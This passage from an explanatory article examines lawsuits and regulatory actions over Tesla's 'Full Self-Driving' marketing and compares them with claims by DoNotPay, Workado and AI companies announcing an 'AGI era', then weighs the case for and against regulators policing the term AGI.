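### Buyers and investors did worse

Private lawsuits over similar claims have been much less successful. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue Tesla together over a statement on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. An appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The three judges held that the buyers could not show they had all been exposed to the statement. They did not decide whether it was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge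 Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

Tesla's way of advertising made it hard to prove that buyers had seen its claims. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes the trial court's finding that the company did not pay for traditional advertising. It reached buyers through its website, social media, press conferences, sales events and Elon Musk's personal Twitter account. AI companies spread their labels in similar ways. A ChatGPT subscriber might have heard "AGI era" from a headline, a podcast or a friend, or not at all, and a court would have to determine which subscribers had heard it and where.

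In December 2025, two weeks before the DMV announced its decision, investors also lost in the same appeals court, which upheld the dismissal of their suit claiming that Tesla and Musk had deceived them about self-driving. *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (Perera, 2025) reports that the investors had failed to identify any false statement they could sue over. The DMV succeeded partly because it did not have to show what each customer had seen.

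### A new name in Europe

After Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, Tesla switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in October 2026, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). The American website kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Dutch regulators had approved a more restrictive version of the system in April and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

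The European and American versions are not identical, but both need a driver's supervision, so the difference can't explain why only one is called "self-driving". Tesla was still seeking approval in other European countries, where a plainer name could help. In the United States it was already selling the system, typically for $99 a month.

### What general AI claims lack

The successful cases had a standard to check the claim against, a named product and a company that had to answer for it.

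| Claim | What a regulator could check | Product | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robot lawyer" | Whether it had been tested against a lawyer's work | DoNotPay's chatbot | DoNotPay |
| "98 percent" accurate | Share of texts classified correctly | Workado's detector | Workado |
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Whether the car needed a driver | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Tesla, which needs a state licence |
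| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Nothing agreed | GPT-6 Astra, by implication | OpenAI, if Brockman was speaking for it |

A label can be judged against what people expect of a human professional, without a formal scale. People knew what a human lawyer was, even though nobody had defined levels of robot lawyer. The same reasoning could apply to "expert-level" medical software if its seller told hospitals that it would do a doctor's job. The existing AGI scales would be hard to enforce, because the OECD's leaves room for expert judgement and the Levels of AGI grid has no fixed tasks or pass mark.

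Responsibility is also less clear when people who don't sell a product repeat the label. Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, but Nvidia doesn't sell Astra. Journalists and forecasters who use the label aren't advertising anything. And no American regulator can stop sales of a chatbot by suspending a dealer's licence, as the DMV threatened to do with Tesla's cars.

### The case against policing the words

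To rule on whether a model is AGI, a regulator would have to choose among definitions that specialists still dispute. Some researchers sincerely argue that today's models already qualify, so a company could be punished for taking one side in a scientific disagreement. The ruling might also be out of date within a year.

The rapid progress of AI is a weaker objection to requiring evidence. Customers in 2021 were paying for a chatbot that could not do a lawyer's work, even if its successor can. The FTC judges the evidence a company had when it made a claim, so later progress doesn't excuse an untested promise. A company that already has good test results can still make bold claims.

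Officials could also stretch the idea of deception to suit their politics. Under a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026, companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws could be charged with deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Their complaint is about what models tell users, not how companies advertise them, and they want the FTC to focus on protecting consumers. But an agency with the power to decide what counts as AGI could misuse that power in a similar way, such as by going after companies whose warnings about AI it disliked.

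Regulators can avoid most of these problems by asking for the tests behind a company's marketing claims instead of defining the term. The Workado order requires the company to have evidence for what it tells customers and to keep that evidence, but it doesn't impose an official definition of accuracy.
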